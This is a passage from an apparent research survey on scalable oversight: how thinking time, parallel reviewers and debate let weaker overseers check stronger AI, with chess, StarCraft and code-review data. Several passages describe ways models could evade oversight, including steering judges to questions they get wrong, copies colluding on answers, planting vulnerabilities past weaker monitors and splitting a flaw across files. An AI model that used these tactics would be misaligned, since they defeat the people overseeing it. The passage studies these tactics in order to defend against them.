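Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol for these problems can do substantially better if it can access human judgement only by asking people questions. This limits how much extra time can help. An overseer who can ask 1,000 times as many questions can handle about five more levels of splitting when ρ is 4, but fewer than two more when ρ is 50.

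### What the theorems assume about players and judges

The proofs treat the human judge's answer to a small enough question as correct, or as correct on average when people vary. Real judges make systematic mistakes, and a debater who knows these mistakes can steer the argument towards a question that people reliably get wrong. Repeating the debate would not help, since the judge would make the same mistake every time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lists errors of this kind as an open problem. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and acknowledges that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

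Cross-examination assumes that a copy cannot tell why it is being asked a question. A restored model has no memory of the debate, but the wording of the question may give it a clue. A copy asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air bubble might guess which step is under attack, and other copies with the same weights might make the same guess. They could then all give the same convenient answer without communicating. "Replaying a model's behaviour from a saved point" covers how real language models behave when researchers restore them.

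Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to relying on a second debater. Debate needs two equally able systems that both have an incentive to argue, one of them truthful, and the paper doubts that developers can count on meeting these conditions. In its alternative, a single AI system has to convince the judge. The system first sends checksums (short numerical fingerprints) of its intermediate results, which commit it to those results, and the judge then spot-checks a few steps. The checksums serve some of the same purposes as copies in cross-examination.

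Their main method works when a small fraction of wrong human answers would not change the result. If that fraction is 1 per cent, the judge needs on the order of 100 spot checks. Their opening example, a long legal contract, may not meet this condition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use the same example and note that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions. A hundred spot checks would probably miss a single misplaced comma, and a debater who knew about it but had no opponent would have no reason to point it out.

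## Games played with unequal thinking time

The formal results describe ideal players, so researchers have to measure how much a fallible player gains from extra time. This is easiest in games, because an experimenter can change one side's thinking time and nothing else, the rules determine who won, and two programs can play thousands of games. If a weaker player with ten times as long as its opponent wins as often as it loses, the extra time makes up for the capability gap between them, at least in that game.

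### The Elo rating

Chess players measure strength with a scale that Arpad Elo devised. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If A's rating is D points above B's, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo lead of 60 points gives an expected score of 0.59, and a lead of 1,000 gives 0.997. At 400 points, the odds are ten to one in favor of the stronger player, according to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, in the statistics magazine *Chance*. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) puts a good club player at 1,600, a master at 2,200, a world championship contender at 2,800 and the chess program Stockfish 16 at 3,544.

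The Elo scale is logarithmic, so if each doubling of thinking time adds the same number of points, it also multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, therefore class game performance among the measures that follow a power law in computation. If we assume that each doubling adds 60 points, it multiplies the odds by about 1.41, so the odds grow roughly as the square root of the time. At that rate, closing a 400-point gap takes 6.7 doublings, or about 100 times as much thinking time, and closing a 1,000-point gap takes 16.7, or about 100,000 times as much.

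### What chess engines gain from a longer clock

In 2016, Andreas Strangmüller used the chess program Komodo 9.3 to test the assumption of a constant gain. Two copies played each other, one with twice as much thinking time as the other, for 3,000 games at each of eight settings. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* records the results. The last column below, wins per loss, is calculated from the wiki's percentages.

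| Longer clock (seconds per game, plus 1% of that per move) | Elo gain over half the time | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 144 | 49% | 7.7 |
| 40 | 133 | 54% | 8.7 |
| 80 | 112 | 58% | 6.8 |
| 160 | 101 | 63% | 7.6 |
| 320 | 93 | 65% | 7.3 |
| 640 | 73 | 70% | 5.8 |
| 1,280 | 59 | 73% | 4.3 |
| 2,560 | 51 | 77% | 4.3 |

Thinking for 256 times as long adds 766 points in total, but each doubling adds about 14 per cent less than the one before. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, all further doublings together would add only about 320 points, so an engine already at the longest setting could never make up a 400-point gap by thinking longer. Under the constant-gain assumption, 100 times the thinking time would be enough.

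Some of the shrinkage comes from draws. With more time, both copies make fewer losing mistakes, so more games are drawn and the score moves towards half. In a forum thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the tester Adam Hair reported that the gain per doubling falls much less when draws are left out. Strangmüller's games fit this, since the copy with more time kept winning about seven or eight games for each one it lost over the first five doublings, and its advantage clearly declined only after that. Chess engines may also have little room left to improve. In a forum post from March 2026, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass says that doubling an engine's speed used to gain about 70 points and now gains the top engines almost nothing. The post gives no measurements, though, and Blass guesses that a version of chess without draws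 would show larger gains.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) reports that language models playing board games also gain about 300 points from a fairly small search budget.

All these tests compare an engine with itself, but an overseer needs to know how much more time a weaker player needs to match a stronger one. The Stockfish project measured this for Stockfish 14 and the newer Stockfish 17. According to *Useful data*, a page of the project's test results, the older engine needs about 6 times as long when the newer one has ten seconds for the game, and about 16 times as long when the newer one has a minute. (The second figure seems to be an extrapolation, since the raw results stop at eight times, where Stockfish 17 was still ahead.) If oversight works similarly, the multiple needed to close a given capability gap depends on how long the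 stronger side thinks.

The project also compared more time with more processors. In one-minute games, Stockfish gained 218 points from eight times as much time and 179 from eight processor threads running in parallel. "Longer thinking compared with more thinkers" covers the same comparison for reasoning tasks.

### What people gain

Human players gain at least as much per doubling of thinking time as engines do, though over a narrower range of times. Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating in chess, rates the quality of people's moves by comparing them with an engine's. A standard game allows 150 minutes for sixty moves, a typical rapid game 25 and a typical blitz game 5. Moves are 240 points weaker in rapid games than in standard games, and 575 points weaker in blitz, each give or take about 25. Each doubling of time therefore adds about 144 points between 5 and 25 minutes, and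 about 93 between 25 and 150.

If each doubling of thinking time kept adding 93 rating points, a player rated 2,800 would need eight more doublings to play like Stockfish 16, or about 640 hours (nearly 27 days) for one game. The gain was already falling, so the player would probably need much longer, and perhaps no amount of time would be enough.

Online players lose a similar amount when they give up time. In some tournaments on the chess site Lichess, players can halve their own clock before the game starts. *Fair time handicaps*, a post on the site, uses tens of thousands of games in which only the higher-rated player did this. With half the time, that player performed 155 rating points worse in five-minute games, 168 worse in three-minute games and 293 worse in one-minute games. These players chose their own handicap, perhaps when they felt confident, so the true effect may differ. In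 the fastest games, part of the loss must also come from the time it takes to move the pieces.

The post's author then worked out handicaps for a tournament among five friends. A player rated 2217 got 1 minute 1 second against 4 minutes for a player rated 1969, and both got two extra seconds per move. Across the tournament, the favourites scored 10½ points out of 20. Fair handicaps should produce a roughly even score like this, but twenty games are far too few to confirm that the handicaps were fair.

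Even the best chess players play worse when they have less time. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared 20 grandmasters in standard and blitz tournaments held in the same Dutch town in 1998 and 1999, using 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. When the average time per move fell from 3 minutes to 7.5 seconds, the average error per move rose from 0.20 to 0.38, where 1 is roughly the value of a pawn. Eighteen of the 20 played worse in blitz. Vidulich and Tsang also describe an experiment in which players thought aloud for five minutes per position. The stronger group chose the first move they mentioned in 73 per cent of easy positions but only 22 per cent of difficult ones, and their final choices were better than the moves they mentioned first.

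Within a single game, the moves that people think about longest are usually their worst. Among players rated 2000 to 2200, Regan found that moves made within 10 seconds were at the level of a 3,235 rating, while moves that took 10 to 15 minutes were at the level of a 1,235 rating. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* reports the same pattern. This is probably because people move quickly when the right move is obvious and think for a long time when they are in trouble. Measuring how much extra time helps therefore requires a time limit set from outside. Records of human oversight could mislead in the same way, because reviewers who make most of their mistakes on the cases they study longest may be spending their time on the hardest cases.

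### Trading training for thinking

A stronger player usually owes its strength to better training, so it also matters how much extra thinking time can make up for less training. Andy Jones measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, to train about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and rated them by having them play each other, with 1,024 games for each pair.

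In Hex, between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute was worth about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones noticed that a very crude model gives the same win rate, if each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Winning at Hex may likewise depend on who finds the better strategy in a pool that grows with compute, but Jones allowed that the match might be a coincidence.

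Jones then varied test-time compute (the computation a model spends on answering) by letting the networks examine from 1 to 512 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold cut in training required about 15 times as much searching to play equally well. At that rate, searching 512 times as much could make up for having roughly 1/200 of the training. For any one network, the gains from searching eventually levelled off.

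Jones had thought that a player needed much less compute at test time than in training, so he was surprised that one kind of compute could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought the reason was that a player choosing a move only has to solve the position in front of it, while training has to prepare it for every position. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later work that found similar growth in strength with training compute in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

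These exchange rates probably overstate how much extra thinking time helps an overseer. A chess or Hex program has the exact rules, so it can try a move, generate every possible reply and detect a win. An overseer who has to decide whether a 50-page plan is safe has nothing comparable to search.

### Leong's StarCraft II test

Leong chose StarCraft II for a 2024 test of slowed AI because, unlike in chess and Hex, play continues while a player thinks. Players gather resources, put up buildings and fight with armies in real time. The test used a text version of the game. Software summarised the situation in words, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo assessed it and wrote a list of actions, which the game carried out in order while the model worked on its next response.

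The model took an average of 6.153 seconds to respond. Leong added delays of up to five times that without changing the model, and ran ten games at each setting.

| Added delay | Average time to respond (seconds) | Wins in 10 games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 | 0 |

Leong had to use the weakest of the game's built-in computer players as the opponent because the model was already too slow for better ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo had won 11 of 20 games against the level 5 opponent when the game paused for each response, but it won none when Leong let the game run. Against the weakest opponent, the model broke even at between four and five times the normal response time. Leong concluded that in certain circumstances "speed is all you need".

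The decline is clear, but ten games per setting are too few to establish its shape. Seven wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The model was also already old. Leong would have preferred o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but outside developers could not intervene in its reasoning.

The model seems to have made mistakes as well as being slow, although Leong says it made the correct decisions at every step and was merely too late. Nearly fourteen minutes into one losing game, it had 12,120 unspent minerals (the game's main currency) and only one building that could train soldiers. It described its 32 workers as its army and the game as still in its early stage. A commenter also found that the interface wrongly prevented players from constructing one type of building until they had constructed another. Leong agreed this was a bug,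 but it affected every setting equally and probably made little difference to the trend.

A more serious criticism is that nobody had trained the model to play slowly. A good slow player would rely on defences that fire without orders and would concentrate on its economy and long-range plans, while a good fast player would direct each soldier individually. A model that learned at one speed and plays at another will do worse than it could. The commenter who raised this warned that such tests will make slowed agents look less capable, and therefore safer, than they are. The commenter suggested training agents from scratch at many speeds in a much simpler game and fitting curves like Jones's.

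An earlier experiment supports the criticism. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (*At Human Speed*, 2018) added a delay to agents that played the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, to bring their reactions down to human speed. The agents' scores fell sharply. To compensate for the delay, the researchers gave some agents a learned model that predicted what the game would look like by the time an action took effect. With a delay of about a fifth of a second, an agent without predictions lost all six of its games against a top British professional, even after a week of training. An agent with predictions won three of eight after three days of training.

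Leong replied that reasoning models might not need such training, because they could work out that they were too slow and change their strategy. A recent benchmark, *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives little sign of this so far. It tested models on six types of game, including versions of Mario, Snake and Tetris, and scored their progress from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond, while Jev, a simpler model that picks from a list of possible actions, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types when the games were paused during each response, but when the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. In Snake, the snake moves every two-thirds of a second, so it makes about 28 moves during a 19-second response. But these games leave hardly any room for a patient strategy, so StarCraft II would be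 a fairer test of Leong's reply.

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) describes how language models in high-frequency trading and a Street Fighter game do best when they balance response speed against answer quality, which does not always mean responding as fast as possible.

Leong's test measured how well a player reacts in a world that keeps moving. It had no overseer to check the model's plans or look for anything hidden in them. A slowed model that loses a battle because its orders arrive late might still write a plan that a faster, weaker overseer cannot judge.

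Pan and colleagues' study comes closer to supervision, although the supervisor is the stronger model. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures and wrote instructions for it. Over two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help during play. Instructions based only on records of failed games did not help. In the first round, the large improvement came only when GPT-6.1-sol could also watch Jev practise with draft instructions and try other actions from saved points in paused games, where its slowness did not matter.

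### Weak players with lying advisers

*Deception Chess*, a small experiment on LessWrong in 2023, directly tested whether a weak player can use advice from stronger players who may be lying. The weak player faces a computer opponent with the help of three stronger advisers. One adviser is honest and two are trying to make the player lose, and the player doesn't know which is which. The organiser meant the advisers to represent AI systems helping people with AI safety research.

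In the first game, the weak player was rated roughly 700 points below the best adviser. The game took about two and a half of the three hours allowed, or around four minutes of discussion per move. The weak player won, but afterwards thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given good advice early on to build trust, and the computer opponent collapsed before the liar had time to betray the player. At one point, the same liar tried to discourage a move that the honest adviser recommended by falsely claiming to worry that the queen might get trapped. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie may have saved the game.

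In the second game, which also had a three-hour limit, a beginner with advisers rated about 1900 lost. The decisive mistake came on move 22, when the beginner took a rook on the advice of one of the liars, while the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible blunder. The beginner said afterwards that he had been sure this liar was lying, whereas the player who won the first game had misjudged the advisers.

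The organiser blamed the blunder on a lack of time, because the beginner feared running out and decided in a hurry. But the game ended after little more than two hours, with most of an hour unused. The beginner also kept misreading chess notation, and the advisers found it hard to explain anything more than a move or two ahead. More time might have helped with the notation, but it is less clear that it would have helped a beginner follow a six-move line that two of the three experts disputed.

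Another commenter pointed out that, with a great deal of time, the advisers could play out each disputed line on the board until the result was obvious. That would resemble debate, with the weak player as the judge. Someone also suggested replacing each long game with several games of 20 to 30 minutes. Playing both lengths with the same people would have shown how much the extra time helped the person being advised, but the organiser ran only the two games.

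## Longer thinking compared with more thinkers

An overseer with spare computing power can let one reviewer think for longer or set many reviewers to work at once. Thinking for longer uses serial compute, in which each step needs the result of the last, while adding reviewers uses parallel compute, in which copies work without waiting for each other. The chess program Stockfish gained nearly as much from extra processors as from extra time, but its processors can search different lines of play, and oversight cannot always be divided this way.

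### Many reviews of the same work

If one review finds a flaw with probability q, and the reviews are independent, then k reviews find it with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each review independently has a probability q = 0.1 of catching a given flaw, then k = 20 reviews will catch it with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. However, twenty copies of one model share their training and probably miss many of the same flaws. If no copy can detect 40 per cent of the flaws, no number of reviews will find more than 60 per cent.

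Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested repeated review. A small Claude model wrote short Python functions, and Dong collected 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set, along with 150 that passed both. An OpenAI model then reviewed each function eight times without seeing the hidden tests. A single review caught 10.7 per cent of the defective functions on average, and eight reviews together caught 30.0 per cent. If the reviews had been independent, eight would have caught about 60 per cent.

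| Reviews | Formula, independent reviews | Formula, 40% of flaws invisible | Dong's measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 57% | 46% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 88% | 58% | 48.2% (three model families) |
| 40 | 99% | 60% | 71% (six model families) |

(Both formula columns assume that a single review finds 10 per cent of all flaws.)

The gains from extra readings shrink quickly but do not stop. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, compared with the 4.8 it would have added if the readings were independent. Gains would shrink this way if some flaws were much easier to see than others, since the first few readings would find the easy ones. Adding other model families helped, but all forty readings missed 32 of the 110 functions.

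Many of the missed flaws may have been impossible to find by reading. Three model families had missed flaws in 57 functions between them, and two AI raters judged that in 44 of these the specification left unclear what the function should do in the case the hidden tests checked. Reviewers did flag some other functions with the same problem, so an unclear specification does not always make a flaw undetectable. But when the specification is unclear, an overseer would do better to ask what the code is for than to reread it.

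Repeated readings also raise more false alarms, because an objection from any one reading is enough to flag a function. Eight readings flagged 16 per cent of the correct functions, and the twenty readings from three families flagged 36 per cent. If 100 functions in a batch of 1,000 were defective, twenty readings at these rates would flag 48 bad functions and 324 good ones, and someone would have to check all 372.

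Asking again removes few of these false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), reviewers who had rejected a correct program accepted it on a second review in only 28 of 167 cases. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) describes adding a separate validator, which cuts false alarms but can discard real bugs.

Still, one model's reviews vary from run to run. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of real code changes, five runs of the same model shared only 27 correctly identified defects. Merging separate reports raised the share of defects found.

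Better instructions can help more than extra readings. When Dong added the sentence "find what the visible tests do not cover" to the reviewer's rulebook, the number of defective functions flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. Flags on correct functions may also have risen, by about 12 points, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no change.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

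The usual remedy for shared blind spots is to use different models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this can help. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

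If two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4 per cent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, this rises to 9.8 per cent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2 per cent, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family cut the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26 and shared mistakes from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. An overseer choosing a second checker should therefore care more about its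 accuracy than about who made it.

Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the right answer for each was the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is φ, a panel of k judges carries as much information as

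k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. For human annotators of the same sentences, Kohli gives 5.8, although it probably helps people that a human majority defined the right answers.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and about one in eleven of their unanimous verdicts was wrong.

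Weighting the votes more cleverly cannot remove this limit. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that any method that picks one of the models' answers is wrong at least as often as all the models are wrong at once. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all 67 models in the study failed together on 5.2 per cent of questions, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predict. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, the joint failure rate was 12.7 per cent.

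Even when one model has the right answer, somebody has to recognise it. In a pool of 15 models, at least one was right on 96.7 per cent of questions from a mix of standard tests, while the best single model was right on 92.3 per cent. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing which model to trust, and the best one closed about a tenth of that gap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) includes a question with nine wrong options on which all 37 models picked the same wrong answer. If models' errors keep becoming more alike as accuracy improves, a capable AI overseer will increasingly share the mistakes of the model it oversees.

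Adding a different kind of checker can bring the checkers' misses much closer to independence. Dong planted faults in 140 scientific datasets. A program built from the data's documentation caught 92, and a language model caught 65. Together they caught 112, compared with the 114 expected if their misses were independent.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) varied the number of overseers in a more realistic setting. A coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The overseers, which were weaker models, scored the patches for anything suspicious. A controller raised the weight of their scores each time a vulnerable patch got through and lowered it each time none did, aiming to hold the rate of vulnerable patches at 5 per cent.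 The rate was 7.1 per cent with one overseer, 6.4 per cent with two and 4.7 per cent with ten.

Adding a second overseer changed little, but this is weaker evidence about detection than it seems, because the controller pushes the rate of bad patches towards 5 per cent however many overseers there are. If the overseers detect vulnerabilities poorly, the controller compensates by rejecting more good work. A better test of extra overseers would fix the rate of bad patches and count how many useful ones survived. The controller was also told immediately whenever it had let a vulnerability through, which a real overseer usually would not be.

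### Steps that have to come in order

Twenty copies of a model cannot finish a 50-step derivation sooner than one copy if each step needs the result of the last, but each copy can attempt the whole derivation. If the model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, a full attempt succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at least one of twenty independent attempts is almost certain to be right. The overseer then has to work out which answer to believe.

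Most jobs mix work of both kinds. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard argument about them in 1967. If a share s of the work has to happen in order, then k workers speed up the whole job by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose one reviewer needs 100 hours to check a plan, 20 to work out how it operates and 80 to check separate details. If only the details can be shared out, twenty reviewers finish in 20 + 4 = 24 hours, about 4.2 times as fast. Adding more reviewers can never bring the time below 20 hours. An overseer who pauses the model for 100 hours avoids this limit, because the pause also gives time for the work that can't be shared.

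*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important machine learning problems need more serial computation, however much parallel computation is available. It compares an easy Sudoku, in which a solver can fill in many blanks independently, with a hard one, in which each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

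Their formal definition counts a problem as parallel if a circuit of polynomial width can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. Finding the largest of a million numbers qualifies, because a knockout tournament takes only 20 rounds. Predicting where a set of colliding billiard balls will end up probably does not, since each collision depends on the earlier ones. A shallower circuit can sometimes solve the same problem as a deep one, but it may need to be exponentially wider.

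A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through it can generally solve only problems whose steps can be done in parallel. When it writes out its reasoning and reads each word back in, it adds serial steps. This gives a theoretical reason to let an AI overseer reason at length instead of collecting thousands of instant verdicts.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is about the hardest cases of each problem. Most cases that come up in practice may have shortcuts, and a rough answer from a parallel method may be good enough. The argument also assumes that some problems that can be solved fairly quickly are inherently serial, which computer scientists widely believe but have not proved.

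Reviewers can check work in parallel even when it was done serially. If the overseen model writes out all 50 steps of its derivation, 50 reviewers can check one step each at the same time. This works as long as a reviewer can judge each step on its own, and the proofs about debate depend on it.

### What longer reasoning gains

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 11 models with different thinking budgets on a benchmark of 820 problems. The problems need little specialist knowledge but combine several kinds of reasoning, and some resemble an overseer's work. In one, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

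Raising the thinking budget from low to high increased six models' scores by 0.62 to 0.92 logits, which are units on a logarithmic scale of odds. On a problem where one logit of ability adds one logit to the score, these gains would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to between 65 and 72 per cent. Patel and colleagues note that these gains are about as large as the gap between two distinct frontier models. Longer thinking can therefore make up for a modest difference in ability, at least if the better model answers quickly.

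The gains then run out. GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 logits from moving from the high budget to the highest, well within the margin of error. The gains also depend on the type of problem. Models that moved from the medium budget to the high one gained 0.26 logits on logical reasoning but only about half as much on world knowledge, where longer thinking does little for a model that never learned the fact.

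*Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of organising a model's work. Having the model criticise and revise its own answer used 9.4 times as many tokens (word fragments) as answering directly, and raised GPT-5's score on the very hard test HLE from 20 to 22 per cent. Access to web search and a Python interpreter helped far more on GAIA, a test that requires looking things up, raising GPT-5's score from 28 to 72 per cent.

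Extra work helped Qwen3-30B, the weakest model in the study, much less on competition mathematics than on programming. On short programming tasks it scored 18 per cent when it answered directly, 64 when told to think step by step and 96 when it worked by writing and running code. GPT-5 scored 85 on the same tasks when it answered directly. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-30B scored 10 per cent directly and no method took it above 12, while GPT-5 scored 90. Qwen3-30B could catch up on tasks where it could run its work and see whether it failed, but the same tools did not help it find the argument for a competition problem. Its direct scores look low for a model of its kind, so the exact gaps may be unreliable.

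Longer reasoning can also worsen performance. Step-by-step instructions lowered GPT-5's programming score from 85 to 70 per cent. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks, designed to look for this effect, on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stays high, so an overseer who tested extra reasoning only on ordinary benchmarks would miss the problem.

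Training seems able to correct some of the harm from longer reasoning. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After researchers rewarded the quality of its reasoning during training, longer reasoning helped, but accuracy peaked at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

A reviewer can also waste extra time by repeating the same approach. In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated robot in household tasks such as packing objects into tight spaces. The basic version succeeded in 8.79 per cent of tasks. With three times as many steps, it succeeded in 8.46 per cent, because it kept going back to the same rooms and retrying placements that had already failed.

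The reflective version took about the same total time and succeeded 33.65 per cent of the time. Before each action it proposed several candidates and scored them, which is parallel work. At intervals it also reviewed what had happened and updated its weights, so that later decisions built on earlier ones. Scoring candidates without the later learning gave a success rate of 12.5 per cent, and learning without scoring candidates gave 11.5 per cent. The two parts worked far better together because better choices gave the model more useful experience to learn from. But this learning depended on seeing what each action did, and an overseer who has to judge a dangerous plan before anyone carries it out cannot get that feedback.

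### Many people with ten minutes each

The non-profit Ought studied how well a group of people can solve a hard problem when each member sees only a small part of it or works on it only briefly. It called this approach factored cognition.

In relay experiments, a programmer spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle and then handed over notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. A team could put hours into a puzzle this way without anyone spending more than ten minutes on it. But if reading the notes takes four minutes, only six are left for new work, and longer notes leave even less. Anything one programmer half understood and did not write down is lost, and the next may spend the whole turn rediscovering it.

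In 2020, Ought reported an experiment that was closer to oversight. The researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps. The participants exposed some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

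Small error rates compound in a procedure like this. If each judge is right 90 per cent of the time, a sound five-step argument gets past all five judges only 59 per cent of the time. Giving each step to five independent judges and taking the majority vote raises this to 96 per cent. But more judges will not help if the missing context misleads them all in the same way. For example, judges who see only a line of praise quoted from a review cannot tell whether it is sarcastic.

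### Which checks split well

An overseer can make good use of many copies of a weak model to search for a known kind of error, because the work can be divided into small, separate checks. In one of Dong's studies, 49 scientific reports contained a number that disagreed with the results file or the log of the computation. A program that traced each number to its source caught all 49. Each number can be checked separately, without any understanding of the science. Confirming that references exist and looking for a familiar type of security hole can be divided in the same way.

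Another 25 reports contained a wrong result that also appeared in the results file and the log. The program caught none of them, since every number matched its source. Finding these errors required asking whether the result made sense, and a language model that read the material caught 23.

Narrowing a reviewer's task can reduce false alarms, but it may also make the reviewer miss more faults. Dong gave a model one step of a scientific program and described the whole research problem as the task. Over eight readings, the model flagged 88 per cent of the faulty steps, but also 69 per cent of the correct ones, sometimes objecting that a single step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions focused on the step, false alarms fell to 36 per cent and detection to 73 per cent, although the drop in detection could be partly due to chance.

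*From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a study of multi-round code review, likewise reports that models are more likely to miss defects that are complex in meaning or do not stand out. They also perform worse as the number of review rounds grows, so they may struggle to track a long history of changes.

Understanding a new idea is the hardest task to divide among reviewers, because a reviewer has to understand the idea fairly well before knowing what its parts are. If twenty people each read one chapter of a textbook in an unfamiliar field, they may not be able to tell whether its central claim is right, while one person who reads all twenty chapters might. So an overseer with an unfamiliar plan to review should probably give the first part of any extra time to one capable reviewer, who reads everything and lists the points for the copies to check.

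That first reading is also the best protection against a flaw that a model has deliberately spread out. For example, one change to a program might store a user's input without checking it, because another file is supposed to do the checking, while a second change removes the check from that file. Either change might look reasonable to someone who sees only one file, so a thousand reviewers with one file each could approve both.

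## Debate experiments with limited judges

Debate is meant to help a reviewer find a flaw that someone has spread across several files by having an equally capable system point to it. Judges often answer better after a debate than before it, but this could be because they spent longer on the question or because they heard an opponent's criticism. To separate these explanations, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, true or false. The judge still spends time on the question but hears no opponent.

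### An hour with a physics puzzle

In OpenAI's 2019 debates about physics puzzles, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. They first planned to show transcripts to large numbers of paid online workers. The workers hurried, so the team switched to very able, motivated judges who could question the debaters. These judges spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

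The extra time did little because the dishonest debater kept moving the argument away from its flaw. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Dishonest debaters also broke problems down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true, so a judge could spend the whole hour checking them and find nothing wrong.

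The team responded by changing the rules instead of giving judges more time. Each round narrowed the debate to one disputed objection, and the judge mainly had to decide the last, narrowest one. Cross-examination took place outside the main debate, so it used none of the judge's time.

### Judges who cannot see the text

Most other early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long passages. The debaters can read the passage, but the judge either cannot see it or has too little time to read it. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues at New York University found that one round of arguments for two competing answers did not help people choose between them. They then added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

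Also in 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had people answer factual questions and time-limited reading questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. They did better than either people or the chatbot alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data and found that people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer the factual questions correctly. The longer conversations may not have caused the errors, since people probably talk longest about the questions they find hardest.

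The reanalysis weakens the idea that careful questioning produced the gains. People could have done as well by relying on their own knowledge where they had it and believing the chatbot about everything else. That strategy stops helping once the chatbot knows everything they know.

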